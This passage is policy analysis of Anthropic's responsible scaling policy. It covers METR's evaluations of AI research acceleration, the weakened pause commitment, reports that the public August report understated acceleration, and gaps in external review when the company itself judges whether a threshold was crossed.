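METR's wide intervals show that the measurement problem is real. The July rewording probably made little difference to whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR found that overall progress had accelerated. The weaker promise to pause is a more serious change. Ambiguous evidence is a reason to leave a larger margin, but it doesn't by itself justify a weaker response once a model crosses the threshold. The argument about competitors could justify a weaker response, but it depends on what other companies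 would do during a pause, which tests of a model can't show.

The events of autumn 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to enforce a threshold of this kind. ETV Bharat reports that METR, which saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Zvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from her colleagues' findings and the policy's text that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then said so itself in its stock-market filing, but it announced no new measures and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

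Anthropic's policy acknowledges that outside bodies should ideally judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. For now, it requires a full external review only if the trust that oversees the company requests one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out information needed to assess the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that one hasn't, the review that might have corrected the mistake may not be required.
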